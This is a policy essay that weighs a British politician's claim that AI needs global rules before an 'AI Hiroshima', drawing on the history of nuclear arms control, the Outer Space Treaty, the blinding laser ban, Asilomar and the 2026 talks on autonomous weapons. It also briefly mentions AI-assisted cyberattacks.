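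This is some evidence that a small event with a clear culprit can prompt a government to act, but it is weak evidence about the international agreement Cooper wants. Information Age wrote that the breach gave the Australian government "more fuel" for AI safety legislation, which suggests that the government already wanted some. The planned laws, due in 2027, are also national, so Australia can pass them without persuading the United States or China.

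The Medicare breach was even less like an AI Hiroshima than the attack on Hugging Face. It killed nobody, and it was invisible until the company responsible chose to report it. Senator Andy Kim told the September hearing that many incidents involving AI agents may never become public.

### Three imagined disasters

In both real incidents, the party responsible eventually admitted it. An admission would be less likely after a larger disaster, which weakens the rest of the comparison with Hiroshima.

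Suppose hackers cut off electricity to a large region for two weeks in winter. People die in cold homes and in hospitals whose generators run out of fuel. Everyone can see the disaster, but the full death toll emerges only when statisticians compare that winter's deaths with those of other winters. One government accuses another of the attack, and the other denies it. Investigators find signs that the hackers used AI, but can't say whether the attack would have failed without it.

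Kurt Gaudette, of the industrial cybersecurity firm Dragos, gave the senators a real example that shows how the argument might go. An AI system guided an attacker towards the control network of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and rapidly tried thousands of password combinations. The attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Gaudette thinks AI isn't necessarily inventing new ways to attack such systems, but is "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry". If the attack had succeeded, people could have blamed the AI system, the attacker or the utility, and each choice would lead to a different remedy, such as password regulation if the government blamed the utility.

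An epidemic could kill far more people than the Hiroshima bomb did, and AI's part in it might never become clear. Governments still disagree about where Covid-19 came from. Even if investigators established that someone had made a virus on purpose, they would still have to find out whether a chatbot had supplied a missing step or only given its user information available in a library. The developer of a closed model may have records that would show which. Bryant mentions that in September Anthropic reported blocking a request to enhance the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes carry. But nobody keeps such records for a model that people download and run on their own computers.

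The last case is a gradual loss of trust in elections. Over ten years, fake recordings and AI-written propaganda might become so common that a third of voters stop believing any result. Nobody would die, and people would also blame social media, politicians and the press, which would be partly responsible. The governments that would have to respond would have won power in those elections, so they would have little reason to call them unsound.

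In *AIpocalypse Now*, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) expects AI to enable the next 9/11, the next global financial crisis, the next pandemic and perhaps the next world war. If AI does its worst harm this way, people may well think of each disaster as a terrorist attack, a financial crisis, a pandemic or a war rather than as an AI disaster. Governments already have ministries and experts for pandemics and bank failures, and they would probably start by fixing those systems.

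The harder a catastrophe is to trace to AI, the less anyone can count on it to lead to rules for AI. This supports Cooper's case against waiting. She presents the danger as learning too late, but governments might suffer a disaster and not learn from it at all. It also weakens her comparison with Hiroshima, because the nuclear precedent is a guide only to disasters whose cause is obvious.

A public already nervous about AI might blame it for a power cut on thin evidence, and a parliament might legislate within weeks, because governments act on what they believe and don't need proof. An international agreement is harder because it needs rival governments to accept roughly the same account of what went wrong, and they are least likely to do so when one of them is accused of causing it.

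### The objection to the image

Some people will feel that Cooper should not have invoked Hiroshima. They may object that the comparison exaggerates, because nothing AI has done comes close to the bombing, or that it disrespects the dead by using the killing of a city's people as a figure of speech about software.

Cooper's wording gives the second complaint some support. Her line about the technology falling "into the wrong hands" doesn't acknowledge that the United States, Britain's closest ally, dropped the bomb with British consent. A survivor might reasonably ask whether Cooper thinks the bomb was in the right hands then.

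Neither the Japanese government nor the main survivors' organisation, Nihon Hidankyo, appears to have responded publicly to Cooper. A month after the essay, Nihon Hidankyo's secretary general, Hamasumi Jiro, spoke to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı for *Japonya'da nükleer karşıtları, atom bombası mağduru "hibakuşaların" sesinin yeterince duyulmadığını savunuyor*. His mother was three months pregnant with him when the bomb fell. His father had gone to work early that morning, about 500 metres from where it fell, and never came home. Hamasumi said about 60% of the dead in Hiroshima were children, women and old people.

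Cooper's defenders can reply that she invoked Hiroshima to make a point about timing, and that the claim about scale came from headlines such as the Guardian's *AI poses 'Hiroshima'-style threat to humanity without global rules, says Cooper*.

This is a good answer to the charge of exaggeration, although a politician who chooses that word should expect the headlines. It is a weaker answer to the charge of misuse, because Cooper could have made the same point about timing by writing "a disaster". The word "Hiroshima" adds the horror of what other people suffered. Like Cooper, survivors invoke the bombing to urge governments to act before another disaster, but they are drawing on their own memories and warning about nuclear weapons. In August 2026, they and anti-nuclear groups were complaining that too few people were listening.

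## How nuclear rules were agreed after Hiroshima

Cooper is right that the nuclear agreements came after Hiroshima, but governments first tried to agree within months of the bombing and failed. The nuclear powers did not sign a treaty that seriously restricted their own weapons programmes until 18 years after Hiroshima, and by then they had been through an arms race and a near-war.

### Warnings before the bomb

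Several people called for an international agreement on the atomic bomb before anyone had used it. The best known is Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who escaped from German-occupied Denmark in 1943 and advised the scientists building the bomb. Bohr expected other countries to build their own before long, and he wanted Britain and the United States to discuss an agreement with the Soviet Union while the three were still allies.

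Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, in May 1944, and the meeting went badly. He then wrote to Churchill on 22 May, warning of how the weapon would change relations between states (Bohr, 1944, *Bohr Letter to Churchill*). Six weeks later he argued in a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, reproduced in Spartacus Educational's *Niels Bohr*, that without an agreement on control, any temporary advantage might be outweighed by a permanent threat to everyone's security. According to a recollection of him in The New York Review of Books, he thought control could work only in "a very open world", where no country could hide what its laboratories were doing.

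Roosevelt was sympathetic, but Churchill angrily rejected the idea, according to the CERN Courier. In September 1944 they met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, and initialled a note. They wrote that the suggestion of telling the world about the project, "with a view to an international agreement", was "not accepted". They also ordered enquiries into Bohr to make sure he leaked nothing to the Russians, according to the text in Atomic Archive's *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944).

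Churchill wanted a British and American monopoly. *First Steps Toward International Control*, the US Department of Energy's official history, describes his fear that Germany or Russia would get the bomb first and use it for blackmail. He and Roosevelt had already signed the Quebec Agreement in August 1943, in which each promised not to use the bomb against a third country, or tell a third country about it, without the other's consent. This agreement came before Hiroshima, but its purpose was to keep nuclear technology from other countries, and Cooper obviously meant agreements to control the technology for everyone.

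Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran much of America's wartime research, were closer to Bohr's view. They thought the Soviet Union could build a bomb within three or four years. Their paper proposed that all countries share their scientific information through an international organisation with access to every atomic laboratory, factory and military site, but the paper never reached Roosevelt.

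The most detailed early warning came from inside the bomb project. In *The Franck Report* of 11 June 1945, a committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory argued that if the United States dropped the bomb on Japan without warning, other countries would struggle to believe that it wanted such weapons abolished (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945). They suggested first showing the bomb to representatives of the Allied countries in a desert or on a barren island, so that America could say it had a weapon it had chosen not to use.

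They also argued that if control was hopeless and an arms race was coming anyway, America should delay the race by keeping the bomb unseen for as long as possible, so that rivals would have to rely on guesswork.

Franck and colleagues proposed two methods of control. An international board could ration uranium ore, with agents living at the mines, so that no country had enough to make bombs. This would be simple but would rule out nuclear power. Alternatively, countries could produce as much uranium as they liked while the board tracked every pound, which would allow nuclear power but require far more trust. They wrote that in either case "no paper agreement can be sufficient", because no country would stake its existence on trusting another's signature.

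They predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome America's head start, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb four years later. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought it would take the Soviets twenty years.

The report changed nothing. A panel of senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory that designed the bomb, told the government that they could think of no demonstration likely to end the war. The panel did urge that President Harry Truman tell the Soviets about the bomb before using it, and a committee of top officials agreed, adding that Truman might propose talks. But at the end of a meeting on 24 July 1945, Truman only walked over to Joseph Stalin and mentioned a new weapon of unusual force, which Stalin had long known about from his spies.

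Those spies are the main reason to doubt that the scientists' plan would have worked, because hiding the bomb to slow the Soviets down makes little sense if they already know about it. The argument about trust is harder to dismiss, but nobody can test it.

The people who knew about the bomb were already asking Cooper's question about "the wrong hands" before Hiroshima. Bohr thought countries should share control of the bomb, while Churchill wanted Britain and the United States to keep it secret. The rest of the world joined the discussion after Hiroshima.

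### The first attempt

On 15 November 1945, about three months after the bombing of Hiroshima, Truman met the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, in Washington. They declared that no country could keep a monopoly on atomic power, as Brown notes in a chapter for Harvard's Belfer Center. They proposed a United Nations commission to work out how countries could share basic science, limit atomic energy to peaceful uses, get rid of atomic weapons and protect themselves against cheating. The UN General Assembly created the commission in January 1946, in its first resolution.

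The Soviet Union had agreed to this but insisted on one change, that the commission answer to the Security Council on security matters. Most members of the General Assembly leaned towards the United States, but the Soviet Union had a veto in the Security Council, according to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*.

Dean Acheson, the number two at the State Department, then chaired a committee to work out what the American government should propose. A board led by David Lilienthal, the head of a public power company, advised the committee, and Oppenheimer supplied the board's main idea. The resulting Acheson-Lilienthal report was ready in March 1946.

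Under the proposed plan, an international Atomic Development Authority would control the world's uranium and thorium at the mine, and would own and run the plants that turned ore into bomb material. Countries and companies could still do work that posed little danger, such as making radioactive materials for medicine. In the *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), Acheson's committee praised the plan for giving the authority only the activities that endangered international security and leaving the rest as free as possible.

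The board wanted the authority to own the plants rather than inspect them, mainly because a plant that makes fuel for a power station can also make material for a bomb. An inspector at a national plant has to work out what its owners intend. If only the authority may run such plants, any national plant is a violation, whatever its owners intend. The board also doubted that inspectors could keep up with the people they were inspecting. The authority would have to be at the forefront of the technology to recognise a new threat, as a Los Alamos National Laboratory history explains, and good scientists would rather develop something than police it. HistoryCentral's *Baruch Plan For Atomic Controls Announced* quotes the board's conclusion that there was "no prospect for security" in a ban enforced only by inspection and "police-like methods".

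The authority would also spread its plants around the world. A country could still seize the ones on its territory, but everybody would know at once, and other countries would have plants too.

Acheson and Lilienthal's advisers left punishments out of their plan to avoid suggesting that they distrusted the Soviet Union. Bernard Baruch, the 75-year-old financier whom Truman chose to negotiate, added them. He presented his version, the Baruch Plan, to the UN commission on 14 June 1946. Violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment, and no country could use its Security Council veto to escape it.

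Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed instead that countries first sign a convention banning atomic weapons, and only then discuss how to make sure everyone obeyed it. He refused to give up the veto.

The disagreement over whether disarmament or controls should come first was probably the hardest to resolve. Under the American plan, the United States would hand over its bombs and knowledge in stages, as controls came into effect. Until it finished, it would be the only country with the bomb, while the Soviet Union opened its territory to foreigners and gave up its own programme. Under the Soviet plan, the United States would disarm first, without knowing whether controls would follow. Each government had good reason to refuse to go first. The United States was also sending its soldiers home from Europe and saw the bomb as its counterweight to the Soviet army.

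Neither side changed its position. The Soviet Union abstained when the commission voted on Baruch's proposal on 31 December 1946, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

Baruch's penalties didn't help, but a milder American plan would probably have failed too. Within weeks of Hiroshima, Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and a Soviet diplomat, A. A. Sobolev, privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside interference. The American offer was not entirely generous either, since officials disagreed about the veto but never considered concessions on the overall plan. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of what this period can teach about other technologies, concludes that radical schemes for control can win broad support in the face of such a danger, but that the support can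 be fragile and cynical.

### From the Soviet bomb to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and Britain tested its own in October 1952. A month after the British test, the United States exploded a hydrogen device hundreds of times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. By then there was no hope of one authority owning everything dangerous, because too many governments already had their own nuclear plants.

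In his "Atoms for Peace" speech in December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower made a more modest proposal. Countries would give some of their nuclear material to an international agency, which would help others use it for power, medicine and farming. After more than three years of negotiation, this led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in July 1957. It promotes civil nuclear technology and inspects nuclear material to check that nobody diverts it to weapons.

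The IAEA inspects plants that others own, which is close to the arrangement Lilienthal's board had said would not work. Governments could agree on the agency largely because it required little of the nuclear powers, who kept all their weapons, and offered other countries help with a technology they wanted.

Meanwhile, fallout was making nuclear testing a public health issue, which gave people a reason to object to the weapons even without a nuclear war. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific was more than twice as powerful as its designers expected. It dropped radioactive ash on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Scientists later found that milk and children's teeth contained radioactive strontium from nuclear tests.

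In 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing and began negotiating a permanent ban. *‘So sophisticated and so barbarous’*, a conference paper on British testing, attributes the pause to worldwide pressure from diplomats and scientists. According to the paper, the pause ended when the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, and Britain and the United States agreed to resume together, underground in Nevada and in the air above Christmas Island in the Pacific.

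In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union had placed nuclear missiles in Cuba. For thirteen days the two countries were closer to nuclear war than ever before or since. On 5 August 1963 they and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which prohibits nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The treaty is partial because it allows underground tests. Negotiators could not agree on inspections for these. Distant instruments could not always distinguish a small underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites in the Soviet Union. The Soviets would accept about three visits a year, but the Americans wanted at least seven. Leaving out underground tests avoided this dispute but greatly reduced the treaty's effect on the arms race. Most of the roughly 2,000 nuclear tests in history took place after 1963, nearly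 all of them underground.

The next worry was how many countries would get the bomb. France tested one in 1960 and China in 1964. President John F. Kennedy had said he feared a world with 15 to 25 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Despite their rivalry, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to avoid that outcome, and the Soviets were especially anxious to keep the bomb away from West Germany.

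The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, is a bargain between countries with the bomb and countries without it. The countries without it promise never to get it and to let the IAEA inspect their civil nuclear material. In return, they have a right to civil nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promise to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The treaty recognises five nuclear powers, the countries that had tested a bomb before 1967. India refused to sign a treaty that let only some countries keep the bomb, and it later built its own.

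| Step | Date | Time since Hiroshima |
|---|---|---|
| UN Atomic Energy Commission | January 1946 | 5 months |
| Final vote on the Baruch Plan | December 1946 | Nearly 17 months |
| First Soviet test | August 1949 | 4 years |
| First British test | October 1952 | 7 years |
| IAEA | July 1957 | 12 years |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | August 1963 | 18 years |
| NPT opens for signature | July 1968 | 23 years |
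| First US-Soviet limits on nuclear arsenals | May 1972 | Nearly 27 years |

These delays are easy to miss in Cooper's version. No agreement prevented the arms race, and the United States had about 31,000 nuclear warheads in 1967, the year before the NPT was signed.

### What brought the agreements about

Cooper's premise is true if it means only that the nuclear agreements came after Hiroshima. The stronger claim, that they happened because of Hiroshima, is harder to support. Shock alone was not enough to produce an agreement in 1946, even though the memory of the bombing was fresh, the public was frightened and governments had a serious plan to consider.

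I think agreement was possible by 1963 mainly because the positions of the two rivals had changed. In 1946 only the United States had the bomb, so any agreement that stopped further work would have left the Soviet Union permanently behind. By 1963 both had hydrogen bombs. The Americans still had many more weapons, but each side could do the other unbearable harm, and both could give up tests in the atmosphere without losing their deterrents.

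Fear of fallout explains why the 1963 treaty bans most of the tests that spread radioactive material and permits the rest. But people had already been afraid of fallout for nine years, so that fear doesn't explain why the treaty was agreed in 1963.

The Cuban missile crisis explains the date better. It frightened both leaders and made them want to show that they could deal with each other. But the United States and Britain had proposed a draft partial test ban in August 1962, two months before the crisis, and negotiators had been arguing over a ban since 1958. The crisis got governments to sign a treaty that diplomats had already largely worked out.

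None of this explains why countries without the bomb promised never to build one. Some had allies to protect them, and many feared a neighbour's bomb more than they wanted their own. They were also offered civil nuclear technology in return, which a plain ban would not have included.

A defender of Cooper could reply that Hiroshima contributed to all of this. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, knew what a nuclear weapon does to a city, and it's plausible that they would have taken more risks over Cuba if they hadn't. But Franck and colleagues expected that using the bomb would destroy the trust an agreement needed. We can't know what would have happened without Hiroshima, but the failure of 1946 is at least consistent with their view.

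The disaster at Hiroshima therefore did less to bring about nuclear rules than Cooper's sentence suggests. This supports her case against waiting. If governments put off AI rules until after a catastrophe, agreement may take another two decades and a second scare.

### Britain's part

Cooper also claimed that Britain helped to build the nuclear consensus. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East paraphrased this as Britain having "helped lead the world toward nuclear safety rules". She was writing about the years after the Second World War, so Churchill's rejection of Bohr in 1944 doesn't contradict her claim, though it is awkward to leave out.

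Attlee has a good claim to credit for the Washington declaration of November 1945, because he wrote to Truman that September to press for talks on the bomb. But he was also preparing for the talks to fail. In December, his ministers approved a reactor to make plutonium.

The McMahon Act of August 1946 then banned the United States from sharing nuclear secrets with any foreign country, including Britain, which had helped build the bomb. At Hyde Park, Roosevelt had promised that "full collaboration" would continue after the war until both governments agreed to end it. But he had shown the note recording this promise to none of his advisers, and after his death American officials had no authenticated copy. Churchill had to send them a photograph of his, as recorded in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. In January 1947 a small group of ministers secretly decided that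 Britain would build its own bomb. The United States resumed full cooperation only in 1958, after Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb.

The test ban is the best example of Britain helping to shape nuclear rules. Harold Macmillan, prime minister from 1957 to 1963, pressed Kennedy for years to keep negotiating, and in spring 1963 the two men wrote jointly to Khrushchev to propose the talks that produced the ban. Britain was one of three countries at the Moscow talks, although the Americans and Soviets settled most of the text. It was included because it tested nuclear weapons. The paper on British testing discusses whether running the arms race or constraining it mattered more to the people in charge, and both clearly mattered to Macmillan's government.

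Britain is also one of the NPT's three depositaries, with the United States and Russia. A depositary keeps the original treaty and receives countries' ratifications. The work is mostly clerical, but the role reflects Britain's part in sponsoring the treaty. In November 1968 Britain became the first nuclear power to ratify it.

So "helped" is fair. "Led" would be too strong for anything after 1945, since the agreements became possible when Washington and Moscow wanted them.

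### The rules in 2026

Cooper cited the nuclear agreements as a model in a year when some of them were failing. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026. It had capped each country at 1,550 deployed long-range warheads. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, which ended the exchange of data, but said it would respect the caps.

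President Vladimir Putin offered to keep respecting New START's limits while Russia and the United States worked out a replacement. Donald Trump turned the offer down, according to *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), an editorial by the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that campaigns for such treaties. The Trump administration wanted a new agreement that included China. In *(Just Like) New START is Over*, a podcast released two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026) discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Any such deal would have run out in August. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said talks should have started "yesterday", DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*.

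Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping discussed nuclear weapons at an 80-minute meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. They declared that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war and promised a "dialogue" on reducing nuclear risks. *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026) lists their other pledges, which include more refined petroleum and legal immunity for state officials. *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) notes that the line about nuclear war goes back to Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev in 1985. The five NPT nuclear powers repeated it in 2022, and they have had a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results on disarmament. It's still better for the three leaders to talk than not to, but no negotiations had begun by December.

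The NPT is in better shape, though its members can't agree on much. Diplomats from 130 countries met in New York for four weeks in spring 2026 to review it and finished on 22 May without a joint statement, for the third review in a row. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes a dispute over Iran. The United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never have nuclear weapons. Iran refused, and objected that the text no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites under IAEA safeguards. The conference president, Do Hung Viet, called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

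The NPT and the Partial Test Ban Treaty remain in force. North Korea is the only country to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, well below the 15 to 25 that Kennedy feared.

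## Whether rules can be agreed before a disaster

The agreements Cooper cited came after Hiroshima, so they don't support her assumption that governments can agree on AI rules before a disaster. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026) argued that fast progress on international rules may become possible only when a crisis makes inaction too damaging. Chatham House published this research paper in March, before it published Cooper's essay.

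### The case for expecting nothing until a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think the main obstacle is what governments want, which better summits can't change. The United States has many of the largest AI companies and sees no reason to bind them by treaty when it could regulate them at home. China can't accept outsiders examining its companies' confidential models and training methods, which verification might require. Smaller powers want access to the technology more than they want limits on it.

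International bodies also can't force anyone to comply, and when they decide by consensus they tend to settle for very little. Regulators know far less than the companies and have far less money. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, while one estimate put the biggest cloud companies' capital spending at $527 billion for 2026 alone. Governments increasingly disagree about basic facts, and it is hard to negotiate over a risk without roughly agreeing how big it is.

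In this account, a crisis can remove some of these barriers until attention moves elsewhere. After a rare and highly visible shock, leaders have to face harms they had ignored, and a few officials or experts can act without waiting for everyone who could normally block them. Lasting rules are more likely if people see the event as a shared threat, someone has recognized authority to respond, suitable institutions already exist, and enough parties benefit from keeping the rules.

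The paper's example of success is the response to the financial crisis of 2007–08. The crisis hit every major economy at once, and regulators understood how it spread. Central banks, finance ministries and the G20, a group of large economies, were already in place to respond. Governments turned an existing forum into the Financial Stability Board, which monitors risks to the financial system, and agreed stricter capital rules for banks.

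The paper's other two crises did much less to advance international rules. In May 2017 WannaCry, malicious software that locked people's files for ransom, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain reorganised how it handles cyber emergencies, but little changed internationally because no institution had the job of responding. Covid-19 killed more than 7 million people by official counts, and estimates of excess deaths are several times higher. Governments argued about where the virus came from, competed for vaccines, and set up hardly any lasting arrangements for handling the next pandemic.

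These cases show that preparation matters, but they are weaker evidence that crises produce rules. The deadliest of the three crises led to some of the weakest rules. And because Wilkinson and colleagues studied only crises, their cases can't show how often governments agree on rules without one.

### Nuclear weapons in orbit

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit, and no country is known to have put one there. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up the bombardment satellite, which would have carried a nuclear weapon around the Earth until ordered down onto a target. The people who lost out were mostly US Air Force generals who wanted to develop it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officers, also objected that a ban without inspections would let the Soviet Union build such a weapon in secret.

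They lost the argument partly because the weapon wasn't very useful. Stephen Buono's history of early American space policy, *The Province of All Mankind*, describes years of official scepticism about it. In September 1962 the deputy defense secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that putting nuclear weapons in orbit was not a rational military strategy for the foreseeable future. The ban also helped the United States present its spy satellites, which it badly wanted to keep, as peaceful by contrast. By the summer of 1963 the Soviets had stopped objecting to the satellites.

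Disagreement over inspection nearly stopped the ban, as it had stopped the Baruch Plan. Kennedy's advisers recommended opposing any ban without inspection, although defence officials also feared that inspectors would learn about the spy satellites. Kennedy overruled his advisers, as Porteous (2025) recounts in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*. In September 1963 an American official told a Soviet diplomat that Washington would not insist on inspection. Gromyko, by then foreign minister, soon publicly proposed a ban. The UN General Assembly passed a resolution the next month, and its wording later went into the treaty.

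Alongside foresight, events in 1962 contributed to the ban. In July the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The test, called Starfish Prime, damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit, and people protested around the world. The Cuban missile crisis came three months later, and Buono writes that the narrow escape made all of arms control more urgent, including this ban. Governments therefore agreed to the ban after a scare, but before any attack from orbit.

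The treaty did not restrict the superpowers' main weapons. It doesn't cover conventional weapons in orbit or nuclear missiles that pass through space. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* describes the superpowers as "foreclosing unattractive avenues for military competition". The Soviet Union had been developing a missile since the early 1960s that would travel part of an orbit before coming down, and it did not give it up when the treaty was agreed. The American government said publicly that this did not violate the treaty, according to The Space Review.

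Verification is still the treaty's weak point. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of developing a nuclear weapon to destroy satellites, and Vladimir Putin denied it. The treaty gives other countries no way to inspect an object in orbit and find out who is right.

### Blinding lasers

By 1995 several armies were working on lasers that could permanently blind a soldier from kilometres away. Sweden had proposed a ban in 1973, according to Laser Focus World's *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*. On 13 October 1995, a conference in Vienna adopted a ban as a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or harm civilians indiscriminately.

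The protocol forbids countries to use or transfer lasers designed to cause permanent blindness. Armies may still use laser range finders and targeting devices if they take care not to blind people with them. Blinding lasers were "on the verge of large-scale production" when governments banned them, according to a Red Cross statement published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. The Red Cross said this was the first time since 1868, when governments prohibited exploding bullets, that they had outlawed a weapon before it reached the battlefield.

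The ban on blinding laser weapons came before they were common, but there were already reports of victims. In *Blinding Laser Weapons Must Be Banned Now* (Ratnasabapathy, 1995), a report from two weeks before the vote, the Red Cross described an American soldier blinded by a flash from an Iraqi bunker in 1991 as one of the first known.

The United States had the most to give up of any country. Human Rights Watch had identified several laser programmes in American military laboratories and described the country as a major opponent of a ban. In September 1995, the Pentagon renounced lasers designed to blind. It still gave up little, because it could keep the lasers its forces relied on, and blinding weapons would have been easy for its enemies to copy.

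The most informative comparison is with landmines, which were the main reason most governments had come to Vienna. According to SIPRI, a Swedish research institute on arms and conflict, the same delegates, working under the same rules, finished the laser protocol but not the tighter restrictions on mines. The harm from mines was far greater and better documented, but in this case at least, the size of the harm mattered less than armies' existing reliance on the weapon.

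### Recombinant DNA

Scientists, not governments, made the rules on recombinant DNA. In the early 1970s they learned to splice genes from one organism into another. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a common gut bacterium, but held off when colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread. In July 1974 he and other leading researchers publicly asked laboratories worldwide to pause certain experiments. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide when work could resume.

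They agreed to restart most experiments under precautions that matched the estimated risk, and to hold off on the most dangerous ones. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the research, turned this into guidelines in 1976. Laboratories lost months of work, and some had to build special facilities. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA and had signed the call for a pause, later argued that the rules were a mistake.

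The pause was fairly easy to arrange because few laboratories could do the experiments, most of them depended on public money, and hardly anyone was yet making money from the technique. The organisers of the Asilomar meeting also kept biological weapons off the agenda. Soviet scientists attended while their government was secretly building a programme to make such weapons with genetic engineering. Asilomar shows that experts can restrain themselves before anyone gets hurt, but it had no effect on a state that wanted the technology for war.

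### Rules that came quickly after a shock

Governments can move fast after a disaster. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and five months later, on 26 September, members of the IAEA adopted two conventions. One requires a country to warn others of a nuclear accident that could spread radiation across borders, and the other sets out how countries help each other in an emergency.

The conventions dealt with the failures everyone had just seen, above all the Soviet silence. They did not require anyone to build or run safer reactors, and a convention on that followed only in 1994. The negotiators also had a head start because they worked from voluntary guidelines the IAEA had published on both subjects in 1984 and 1985.

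The hotline between Washington and Moscow has a similar history. In April 1962, the United States suggested rapid communication between heads of government as part of a disarmament proposal. During the Cuban missile crisis that October, messages between the two leaders took hours to arrive. The two governments agreed to set up a direct telegraph link in June 1963.

In both cases the shock led governments to adopt modest measures that officials had already thought through. The history of the 1963 test ban fits this pattern too. The pattern suggests that the choice between early and late rules is less stark than Cooper's sentence implies, since some of the fastest "late" rules depended on early work.

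### Four conditions, applied to AI

The three early successes share features that suggest when governments can agree on rules in advance. Governments gave up something of low military value, few actors had to cooperate, the line between what was allowed and forbidden was fairly clear, and complying cost little. Three cases are too few to prove a pattern, but the failed landmine talks lend it some support, because neither the military value of landmines nor the cost of complying was low.

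Frontier AI's military value makes rules harder to agree. Washington and Beijing both see it as a source of national power, and a model that writes software can also find flaws in an enemy's software. Undetected cheating would also matter more than it would have in space. If the Soviet Union had secretly put a few bombs in orbit, the United States would still have had its missiles and submarines. A country that secretly kept improving its AI while its rival stopped might gain a lead that its rival could not close.

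A handful of American and Chinese companies build the most capable AI models, so two governments could regulate nearly all of them. But open-weight models with similar capabilities follow within months, and anyone can run those. A rule that depends on having few actors would therefore work only for the newest systems, and only until open-weight models caught up.

A clear line is harder to draw for AI than for nuclear weapons in space, which are either in orbit or not. Nobody can point to the moment at which a general-purpose model becomes dangerous, and developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Negotiators could base the line on computing power used in training, for example, but a better method can make a smaller model just as dangerous.

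The cost of compliance depends on the rule. Testing a model before release, or telling other governments about a serious incident, costs little compared with what companies spend building a model. Stopping development would cost companies and their investors enormous sums. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that companies have commercial reasons to resist even transparency, since secrecy and speed help them compete.

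General limits on how capable AI may become therefore fail most of these conditions, and it would be surprising if governments agreed to them without a shock. Narrower rules meet more of the conditions. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country wanted to hand that decision to a machine, so both gave up almost nothing by making the promise, and neither demanded inspections. The promise is a small step and only a statement, but the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit also began as a statement.

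Cooper's premise is plausible if "rules" means a few specific prohibitions and duties to share information, but it has much less support if she meant something on the scale of the nuclear agreements.

### The talks on autonomous weapons

Governments have been testing whether they can agree early on AI since 2013, when members of the convention that produced the laser ban decided to discuss autonomous weapons. These weapons can select and attack targets without a person deciding on each attack. Campaigners saw the laser ban as the obvious model, and Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* made that case to the delegates. In *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2015) accepted that new regulation was needed but argued that Human Rights Watch had ignored crucial differences between the two kinds of weapon.

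Eleven years later, events favour Crootof's view. On 21 November 2026, countries at a conference in Geneva agreed to work for two more years on a possible accord, without deciding whether it would be legally binding. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had hoped for a legally binding deal in 2026. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, calling the outcome a "significant achievement" while conceding that people could see the glass as half empty.

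A clear majority had backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, but the delegates spent the last night arguing over the wording. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at about two in the morning the draft still had countries agreeing to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions was gone. Løvold publishes with Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, so his judgement of the result is partisan. However, ABC News also describes a softened agreement and reports that activists blamed Russia and the United States.

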